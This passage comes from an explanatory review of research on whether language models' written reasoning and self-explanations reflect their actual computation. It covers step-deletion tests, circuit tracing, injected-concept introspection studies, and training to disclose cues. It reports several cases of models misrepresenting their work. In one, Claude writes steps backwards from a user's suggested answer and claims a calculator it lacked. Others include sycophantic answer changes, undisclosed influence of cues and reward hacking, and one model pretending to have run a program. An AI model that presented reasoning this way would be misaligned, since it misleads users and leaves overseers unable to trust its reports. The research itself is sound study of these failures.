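| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, meaning steps that don't determine the answer, while models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini, do use their steps.

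The result for o4-mini is hard to believe. The task was to say whether a movie review was positive or negative, and the review stayed in the prompt throughout. Random guessing would match the model's earlier answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when it had the review and one sentence of reasoning. Shuffling the sentences changed 91% of its answers. Most likely, o4-mini often failed to return a usable answer to these follow-up questions, and the scoring counted that as a change.

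A similar problem may affect Kimi-K2.5, which scored 0% to 3% on the reviews when it had to answer without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried three ways of asking and concluded from the scores that Kimi can't do the task without written steps. But guessing would score far higher, which again suggests that answers were missing.

The claim about training also fits poorly with the other studies. Of the models Jia and Mu tested, the reasoning model was the least likely to follow the written steps, and in experiments by Boppana and colleagues, R1 often settled on easy answers early.

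The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude are more credible, but they don't prove that the original reasoning was decorative. A model still has the question after any deletion, so it can answer it again. The deleted information may also appear elsewhere in the chain. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning about a single review, which is absurd. That addresses repetition within the chain, but not the model's ability to answer again from the question.

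A test with artificial reviews was more informative. When a review contained one clear signal, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed 3% to 18% of answers from Claude, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. When the signals conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", the deletion changed 28% to 35% of answers. Much of the advice people ask for involves conflicting considerations, such as a low rent and a long commute, so the written steps in that advice may matter more than those in a simple classification.

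Prompting a model to justify its steps did not make its answers depend noticeably more on them. Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but deleting a step changed the answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% before.

### Why the tests can disagree

The studies use the same words, such as "decorative", for different findings. Suppose a model can work out a 4% rent increase only by writing out the calculation, and always gets it right when it does. Each test could give a different impression of the line "New rent: 1,150 × 1.04 = 1,196".

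| Test | Result | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain before the line and ask for the answer | Wrong answer | The model needs to write more |
| Change 1,196 to 1,186 and let the model continue | 7,008 | The line determines the answer |
| Delete only this line from the finished chain | Still 7,038, because the next line repeats 1,196 | The line doesn't matter |
| Resample from before and after the line | 7,038 every time | The line doesn't matter |

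All four results are correct and describe the same model. Cutting the reasoning short shows whether the model can answer without writing more. Planting an error shows whether it relies on the steps already written. Deleting a step shows whether it can recover the missing piece, and resampling shows whether a step made the outcome more likely than it already was. A claim that a model "doesn't use its reasoning" needs support from more than one of these tests.

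The studies do agree that written steps tend to have little effect on the answer when a question is easy for the model, and more when it is hard. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to ChatGPT, since a question that is hard for Gemma may be trivial for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that newer models can do more without written reasoning, so the level of difficulty at which the steps start to matter is also changing.

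*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school math problems often come with invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. This seems to conflict with the idea that models depend on their steps when a problem is hard. One possible explanation is that harder problems take more lines, which leaves more room for mistakes that don't affect the answer.

A right answer also doesn't show that the model used the steps as presented, so checking the answer is no substitute for testing the steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared the earlier steps that each step logically needs with those the model drew on. When an answer relied on steps that didn't logically support it, the model tended to be less certain, but relying on such steps was only weakly and inconsistently linked to mistakes.

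### Trying it in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can plant an error in the steps the model writes in its reply, though they can't edit its hidden chain of thought. The tenant could paste the question and the first two lines into a new chat, change 1,196 to 1,186 and ask the model to finish the calculation. If the model answers 7,008, the written figure can determine the result.

An answer of 7,038 would show much less, because the model may have solved the whole problem again in its hidden reasoning. To avoid this, Jia and Mu made their models continue directly from the altered step, since a model asked in a separate turn can start again from the question. The tenant can make starting again harder by giving the model only the two results, without the original rent or the 4% increase. The answer would then have to depend on the written figures, but this wouldn't show whether the model had relied on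 them when it could see the full question.

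## Comparing the explanation with the model's internal computation

Hint tests and step tests change the text that a model reads or writes and then look at the answer. They can show that a remark or a written figure mattered, but not how the model used it to reach its answer, because very different computations can produce the same text. To solve 36 + 59, for example, a model might add the columns and carry the 1, or it might combine a rough estimate with a memorized last digit. Both methods give 95, and both give 96 if the 36 becomes 37. If asked how it did the sum, the model might describe carrying the 1 in either case, because that is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from. Mistakes could reveal the method, but a good model rarely makes any on sums this easy, so researchers have to look at the computation itself.

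### Activations, features and probes

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the model's weights, activations depend on the text, so they contain whatever information the model has computed about a particular question.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activations that tend to appear with one recognizable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. One common tool, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of these patterns and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. People or language models then label each feature by reading texts in which it appears, but the labels can be too broad or wrong.

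A probe is used to detect one chosen piece of information in a model's activations. For example, researchers collect the activations a model produces on texts that do and don't mention kidney disease, then train a small program to tell the two apart. Boppana and colleagues used a probe to estimate R1's confidence before it had written anything.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 when the context mentions kidney disease and 0 when it doesn't. Later layers calculate a score of 4h₂ − 2, which sets the probability that the model warns against ibuprofen. A probe that reads h₁ always correctly identifies whether the context mentions the disease, even though h₁ doesn't affect the score.

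| Change inside the network | What the probe reports | Score | Probability of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kidney disease | 2 | 88% |
| Set h₁ to 0 | No kidney disease | 2 | 88% |
| Set h₂ to 0 | Kidney disease | −2 | 12% |

The probe reads a number that has no effect on the advice. Researchers can discover this by changing activations while the model runs and checking whether the advice changes. This intervention is a removal test inside the network, and it has the same limitation when information is duplicated. If later layers could use either of two duplicate numbers, changing only one might have no effect.

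### Tracing a circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, arrived at particular words. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the parts of the model that process information at each token. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which people can interpret.
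2. For one prompt and one token of the reply, calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to that token. The result is a network diagram called an attribution graph.
3. Discard the minor features and group the rest by hand.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap the features in the graph, and check that the output changes as predicted.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute model, which copies the original imperfectly. In one example, Claude answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, it appeared to work out "Texas" first. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", which showed that it did use the intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

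### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph contained parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

Anthropic's researchers checked this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Claude then answered 98, which changed the last digit but not the tens digit, as one would expect if separate paths supply them. The 8 matches 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that would match 6 + 6.

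Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude also used the memorized fact when predicting the year of a journal's 36th volume in a list of academic references. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, since Claude did use the last digits, 6 and 9. But the tens digit came from an estimate that the explanation leaves out, and the method they found did not include carrying the 1.

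Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, which does nothing to make a model's explanation of addition agree with the method it uses. The model learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it learns to add by whatever method improves its predictions.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

The addition explanation came after the answer. In another case, the misleading text was a chain of thought that came before it. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand as 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at the user's answer. (The cosine is actually about 0.755, with the angle in radians.)

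According to the graph, Claude produced the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its reply away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer, and each time Claude wrote steps leading to the new one. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, changing the suggestion didn't affect the result.

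Changing the suggestion is an ordinary hint test, so the text alone was enough to show that the user had influenced the answer. The internal evidence also shows how this happened. A reader of the chain of thought would think that Claude had calculated a cosine and then multiplied it by 5, but Claude had started from the product.

Without a suggested answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but that is weaker evidence than the backward division, because the method may have missed a calculation.

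The graph also couldn't show why Claude used the user's answer at all. Models move information between tokens through attention, and the method copied the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of those patterns to the graphs.

### How much the method captures

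Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model did. The cases show that explanations can misdescribe the computation, but they don't establish how often this happens. The interventions can also exaggerate a feature's effect, because the researchers usually set the feature to a negative multiple of its normal value instead of switching it off.

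Some stated reasons match the model's internal computation. In one medical example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and slightly abnormal liver tests. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared in the conversation. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

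In another example, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude suggested asking about chest pain, and one reason it gave was that chest pain could indicate something life-threatening. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the danger had influenced the suggestion, which someone relying on Claude's advice would want to know.

### Concepts shared by the answer and the chain of thought

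In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure faithfulness inside the network for whole sets of questions. They used five open-weight models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once directly and once after a chain of thought, and the researchers kept the questions on which the two answers agreed.

They then listed the features that were active in both runs at the point where the model gives its answer. They removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the effect:

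Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

If the probability of the answer fell from 90% to 30%, Δp would be 0.6. Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of random features had almost no effect.

The two runs generally shared many concepts, but the amount of overlap barely predicted how much the answer depended on them. Of the questions with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with about 50% expected by chance. As with probes, finding the same concept in the chain of thought and the answer is poor evidence that the concept produced the answer.

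The written reasoning was not a reliable guide to the model's internal computation either. When Gemma-2-9B answered a question about saving Chinese folk culture, some concepts that strongly affected its answer never appeared in its written reasoning, and some of what it wrote did not correspond to any of the most active features.

Wang and colleagues treat a high Δp as a sign of a faithful chain of thought, but their test starts from features that the two runs share, not from the reasons in the text. It is therefore better at showing which concepts affect the answer than whether the explanation includes them. Suppose a feature for "the user always takes it" is active in both runs and pushes the model towards saying that ibuprofen is fine. Removing that feature would produce a high Δp, and the chain would count as faithful even if it never mentioned the user's remark.

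### Can a model observe its own activations?

After-the-fact explanations would be better evidence if models could observe their own activations and report on them. This is hard to test because it requires knowing what the correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey got around this problem by inserting a known concept into a model's activations.

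To represent bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference went into the model while it answered a different question:

new activations = activations + strength × (bread − average)

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The model had to report detecting a thought before naming the concept. Otherwise it could have started talking about bread and inferred from its own words that a thought had been injected.

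Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, the released Claude models reported no thoughts in 100 trials, which would still be quite likely if the true false-alarm rate were 1% or 2%. Base models, which are not trained as assistants, often reported thoughts that weren't there. Success also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 suggested in 2 of 50 replies that it had recognized the injected concept.

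Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking ChatGPT "Why did you say that?" Lindsey forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Claude normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before the forced word, Claude more often said that the word was intentional, and sometimes gave a reason why it had come to mind. So its reply depended partly on its earlier internal state, but the reason was made up.

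#### Replications and yes-bias

Outside researchers can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models. The table gives each rate at the layer where it was highest, counting only coherent replies. Qwen's two rates peaked at different layers.

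| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Lindsey's 20% counts only answers that named the concept, so it should be compared with the 13.9% and 12.9%. The models detected that something had happened far more often than they identified what it was. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect an anomaly without detecting its content, and then make the content up.

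Part of the detection rate may come from a tendency to answer yes. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. Even at a layer and strength where these rates differed, Qwen claimed that it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported its own injections more often than it made either claim, so this tendency doesn't fully explain the detection rate there.

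*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Claude, more likely to answer "yes" in general, even to questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The paper notes that larger models may not have this problem. Lindsey found no increase in Claude's "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

#### Does noticing something odd count as introspection?

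Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even real detection of an injection is weak evidence of self-observation. In Lindsey's trials, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model could succeed by reporting anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any injection into its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these prompt effects as injections too, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

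Singh and colleagues also reexamined an experiment on what happens inside a model when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. The researchers sorted such cases into three groups by the model's activations and asked the model to predict the group. When the predictions concerned their learned answers, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%. A simple probe that used only the input representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", did slightly better, at 50% and 57%. The probe may have had more examples to learn from, but its success shows that a model could make these predictions without observing its own activations.

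*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defends a weaker standard, under which detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on reading earlier output, and isn't just the result of the injected concept directly influencing the answer. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states, and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) as a first step towards finding one.

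The choice of definition matters little to someone asking why ChatGPT recommended a drug. That person needs the model to identify which fact changed the advice, and a model that notices a disturbance but guesses "apple" can't do that. The Claude results also predate Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. (Training models to report their own computations is a separate approach.)

### Who can do this

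ChatGPT's users and developers who use OpenAI's API cannot use any of these methods, because they get text and no activations. Anthropic has published its tracing software, but it works on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers could use it to study OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, though the results might not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even with access to the weights, tracing a model's computation takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, and Lindsey and colleagues usually needed an hour or two to understand its overall structure, plus time for interventions. At that rate, tracing every token in a 1,000-token chain of thought would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A researcher could save most of that time by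 tracing only the tokens that matter, such as the 0.8 in the cosine problem, but would first have to identify them.

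## Training models to explain themselves more accurately

Tracing a model's computation takes too long to be practical for checking everyday answers, so it would help if developers could train models to report what influenced their answers. Training that rewards only right answers doesn't do this, because it gives no extra reward for accurate explanations. Researchers have tried rewarding models for disclosing influences, removing those influences, checking whether explanations predict a model's behavior, and making answers depend on the written reasoning steps.

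### Disclosing an influence

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to mention cues that had changed its answers. They first used a hint test to find cases where a cue had changed the answer but the chain of thought didn't say so. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 lightly edit the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended with the answer the cue pointed to, and trained Llama on the edited text.

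One question concerned a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. Llama chose C when it answered normally. As a cue, the researchers forced it to answer B first, then asked it to reason from scratch. Much of the legal analysis remains in the edited reasoning, but the stated reason for choosing B is the earlier answer.

Training used only two kinds of cue, but the rate at which Llama mentioned other kinds also rose, from 8% to 43%. The researchers then added a second stage of training that rewarded wrong answers when a cue pointed to them. Llama learned to follow the cues almost every time and mentioned them 94% of the time, compared with 11% without the first stage. For three cues left out of both stages, the rate was 74%, although all the cues were fairly similar.

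The first stage lowered accuracy on ordinary exam questions from 73% to 70%. During the second stage, the disclosures became less informative. Early ones often included both the answer the cue suggested and the one Llama would otherwise have given, while later ones mostly just mentioned that there was a cue. By the end, Llama mentioned the cue almost every time. That was reasonable in an experiment where the cue always decided the answer, but users would learn very little from a model that attributed its answers to every remark they made.

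With OpenAI's "confessions" method, from December 2025, the model answers first and then discloses what it did in a separate report, rather than in its reasoning. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. A model that had pretended to run a program, as ChatGPT-CARE did, could therefore admit it in the report without being penalized.

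Grading is likely to be the weak point. A grader can look up whether a program ran, but not whether the remark "I always take it" made the model more likely to suggest ibuprofen. The model also explains its answer after giving it, so the explanation may be honestly mistaken.

### Removing the influence

Consistency training aims to teach the model to answer the same way with and without a cue, so that the cue has no effect to disclose. For the ibuprofen question, developers could collect the model's reply to the question without the remark about habit, then train the model to give the same reply when the remark is included.

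Turpin and colleagues compared one version of this method with their own. The table covers the cues that neither method used in its first stage.

| First stage | Mentions the cue, before and after the flawed rewards | Follows the cue without saying so, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8%, then 11% | 9%, then 88% |
| Training to mention cues | 43%, then 94% | 6%, then 6% |
| Consistency training | 4%, then 1% | 2.5%, then 99% |

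Consistency training worked best until the second stage, when the model was rewarded for following a cue on 90% of the questions. The cues' influence then returned in full, and the model almost never reported it. That reward rate made the test harsh, but the result shows the risk of relying on a model having no bias to report.

With tailored answers, developers also have to decide in advance which facts about the user should change the advice, such as kidney disease, and which shouldn't, such as a habit. If they choose badly, the model may learn to ignore useful context and go back to generic answers.

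Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Pres, Li and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that consistency training has amplified sycophancy in models built to study it. This could happen because a model that never finds fault with anyone gives the same verdict on the sister's wedding whoever is asking.

### Explanations that predict behavior

A good explanation should let a reader work out what the model would have said if the question had been different. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this into a training signal:

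1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Give a second model the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer. Ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, treat the chain as a good example. If it is wrong, have the first model rewrite its chain to state the cue's influence, and keep a rewrite that makes the prediction right.
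4. Train the model to write more chains like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones.

In one example, a woman ate a donut that her husband had said he was saving for the morning. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and says they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, called the act minor and answered no, without saying the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it reasoned that the answer would normally be yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no. The model is just as sycophantic as before, but the user can now see that their opinion changed the answer and knows to ask again without giving it.

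Hase and Potts score how well the second model detects a cue's influence with

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model scores 0 if it always attributes its answers to the cue or never does. On four sets of questions, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points out of 100. On a set about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points. The large Qwen3 model scored 25 points higher with training than with the best prompt, so an instruction to explain faithfully is a weak substitute for training.

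The improvement carried over to some cases the models hadn't been trained on. The large Qwen3 model's score rose from 35 to 70 on new cues. A smaller gpt-oss model trained on general exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other question sets, including a medical one.

The improvement from training hardly carried over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Even when Hase and Potts trained on such cues, the score rose only from 53 to 57, whereas it rose from 34 to 72 for cues that favor an answer. Much of what people tell ChatGPT counts against an option, for example that a friend disliked the area around the Oak Street apartment.

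Predictions also improved less, by about 2 points, when the changed question was a more general variation, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". On two of the four sets, a second model given only the answers improved too, so the gains there came only from the model's answers becoming easier to predict. Training on either cues or these variations didn't help with the other.

#### The self-consistency proposal

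Pres and colleagues argue that developers should treat all such problems as failures of self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, but sycophancy and false explanations only become visible when someone compares several replies. They propose adding that comparison to the training objective:

training score = usual score + λ × consistency

In the simplest case, consistency is 0 when a group of replies fits together and −1 when it doesn't, and λ sets the weight of this term. The group can be two answers to the same question asked by users with different opinions, as in consistency training, or an explanation and the behavior it describes. If a model's explanation is that it advised against ibuprofen because of kidney disease, but it gives the same advice when the disease is removed from the prompt, the pair scores −1.

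Training can fix that mismatch by changing either the explanation or the advice. Changing the advice would make the stated reason true, but the advice could get worse if there was another good reason to avoid the drug.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score well by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. For example, "I considered everything you told me" is consistent with almost any advice. They therefore want to keep rewarding helpful, specific replies. Their paper is an argument for a research program, and they leave open how much training for consistency would reduce performance on other tasks.

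### Making the answer depend on the written steps

A model can disclose a cue and still ignore the rest of its reasoning. Prompting does little about this, as Basu and Chakraborty found when they asked a model to justify each step. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, instead try to make the question affect the answer only through the chain of thought:

P(answer | question, chain) = P(answer | chain)

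Once the chain of reasoning is fixed, changing the question should not change the answer. A program meets this condition easily, because the computer sees only the code. The condition is much harder to meet in ordinary language. A question can have one right answer but many valid chains, so there is no single correct chain to train on. If the chain alone has to determine the answer, the model may learn to write chains that simply state the answer. Prose also relies on the question for its meaning. For example, "the second one is cheaper" is useless to someone who can't see the options.

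CASE therefore starts with a normal model and trains it on four kinds of example. The rent question can illustrate them.

| Question | Chain of thought | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rent question | Correct steps | 7,038 |
| Rent question | Steps using 1,186 as the new rent | 7,008 |
| Rent question with "I think it's 7,500" | Correct steps | 7,038 |
| Blank | Correct steps | 7,038 |

In the last three rows, the model learns only the answer, so that it doesn't also learn to write wrong steps. After training, the software prevents the model from drawing directly on the question while it writes the answer, but leaves the options visible in multiple-choice questions and the statement visible in true-or-false ones.

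On easy science questions, replacing Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning chain with dots changed 4% of its answers before CASE training and 64% after. Keeping the chain but replacing the question changed 36% of answers before training and 0.2% after. CASE had the best combined faithfulness score for all three small models on all four sets of questions, and its average accuracy of 74.9% was roughly the same as that of the best competing methods.

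Most of the gain came from blocking access to the question. On the easy science questions, the combined score rose from 0.165 to 0.217 with training alone, 0.627 with blocking alone and 0.646 with both. Replacing the chain with dots is bound to hurt an answer that can't draw on the question, so some of this improvement comes from how the test works. The same blocking applies to any set of questions, which probably helps explain why the gains transferred well to new sets. On a true-or-false set, where the statement stayed visible, replacing the question changed more answers after CASE than before it for two of the three models.

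Blocking also leaves an indirect route open, because the model processes the chain with access to the question, and the chain's activations can carry information that its words don't. A chain can also meet the condition while omitting a remark, such as "I always take it", that shaped its argument.

### Reporting on internal computations

Interpretability experiments can supply training labels too. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what a feature responds to, to predict what happens when researchers swap activations, and to say how an answer would change if a hint were removed.

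On the last task, the untrained Qwen3-8B's predictions were exactly right 8.9% of the time. It predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, but about half of its answers changed. After training, its predictions were right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, was right 58.1% of the time.

Li and colleagues take this gap as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Singh and colleagues reply that a model already works with its own activations, while a different model first has to translate them, so the first model could have an advantage without introspection. An even simpler explanation is possible for the hint task, because a trained copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would say without the hint by answering the question itself.

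Training changes the model, so its explanations may describe an earlier version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this needn't happen. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior while penalizing changes in that behavior, but it still changed somewhat. When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behavior better. Each model was trained on a single task with one kind of cue, so it isn't clear whether this would work for explanations in general.

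*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of predictions, including how likely a model is to answer correctly and which change to a prompt would alter its answer. In one case, a misleading addition to a school math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten tries, but when asked, GPT-5.5 predicted that the addition would not change its answer.

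Raw accuracy overstates a model's skill on such tests. A model whose answer changes in 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a simple rule like this would get. Reinforcement learning raised the remaining score in three families of open-weight models, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks they weren't trained on. The researchers caution that the models may have learned more about how language models behave in general, without gaining any special access to their own decisions.

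### Right reports for the wrong reason

For most explanations, nobody knows the true cause, so training can only reward explanations that pass a test. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the cause is known exactly. They trained small models to report a number from inside their own network, such as the activation of one neuron.

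After ordinary training, the models reported the activation accurately on normal text. The researchers then changed the activation while the model was running. If it is usually around 2 for a certain word and they set it to 9, a model that reads the activation should report 9. In many cases, especially for later layers, the reports were unrelated to the new value. The models had learned to guess the activation from other information that usually goes with it.

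Tang and colleagues fixed much of this by setting the number to random values during training and rewarding the model for reporting those values. Reports on normal text stayed accurate, and they improved most on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the skill didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. It also seemed to depend on the adapter changing how the model processed the text, because reports didn't follow the new values when the adapter was switched off during that processing.

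Researchers can't control a model's reason for recommending an apartment by setting a single number to 9. The closest they can come is to add or remove a fact in the context, as Hase and Potts do with cues, but this only tests the influences they have thought to vary. A model could also learn to say "your opinion influenced me" whenever a user states an opinion, and be right often enough to earn the reward.

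For high-stakes uses, Li and colleagues recommend checking self-descriptions against experiments, however well the model has been trained. A ChatGPT user can ask, "Would your advice be different if I hadn't said that I always take it?" and then check the reply with a removal test.

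## How explanations affect the people who read them

Training can make a model's explanations more accurate, but an accurate explanation is only useful if it makes people more likely to follow the model's advice when it is right and to reject it when it is wrong. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. Both are common. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was right.

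Asking people how much they trust a model doesn't measure their reliance on it, which is about what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its supporting evidence. The 26 users said they trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people each get a yes-or-no recommendation, and half of the recommendations are wrong. A person decides correctly by following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one.

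| What accompanies the advice | Follow right advice (of 50) | Follow wrong advice (of 50) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| A persuasive explanation | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| An informative explanation | 40 | 20 | 70 |

The persuasive explanation gets 20 more people to follow the advice, but decisions are no better overall. They would improve if the adviser were usually right. With 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, the same rise in how often people follow advice, from 60% to 80%, would increase right decisions from 58 to 74, even though the explanation still wouldn't help people identify which advice to reject. They would also follow 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations instead of 6. Most of the experiments below use advice that is wrong about half the time, so they are better at showing whether people can spot mistakes than at predicting how well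 people do with ChatGPT.

### Explanations increase agreement

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, going by its explanations. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The main measure was

P(reader is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one)

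People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some replies gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

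*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with sources. Each of 308 US adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions after reading replies from a fictional model, which was wrong half the time. Some replies contained only an answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links or both.

| What the reply added | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
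|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers is high even in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65.3% wanted to ask one when the answer came without an explanation or sources, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation.

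### What readers make of displayed reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of text that chatbots present as reasoning. They gave each of their participants, who were high-school graduates, eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right. Each group had 25 people.

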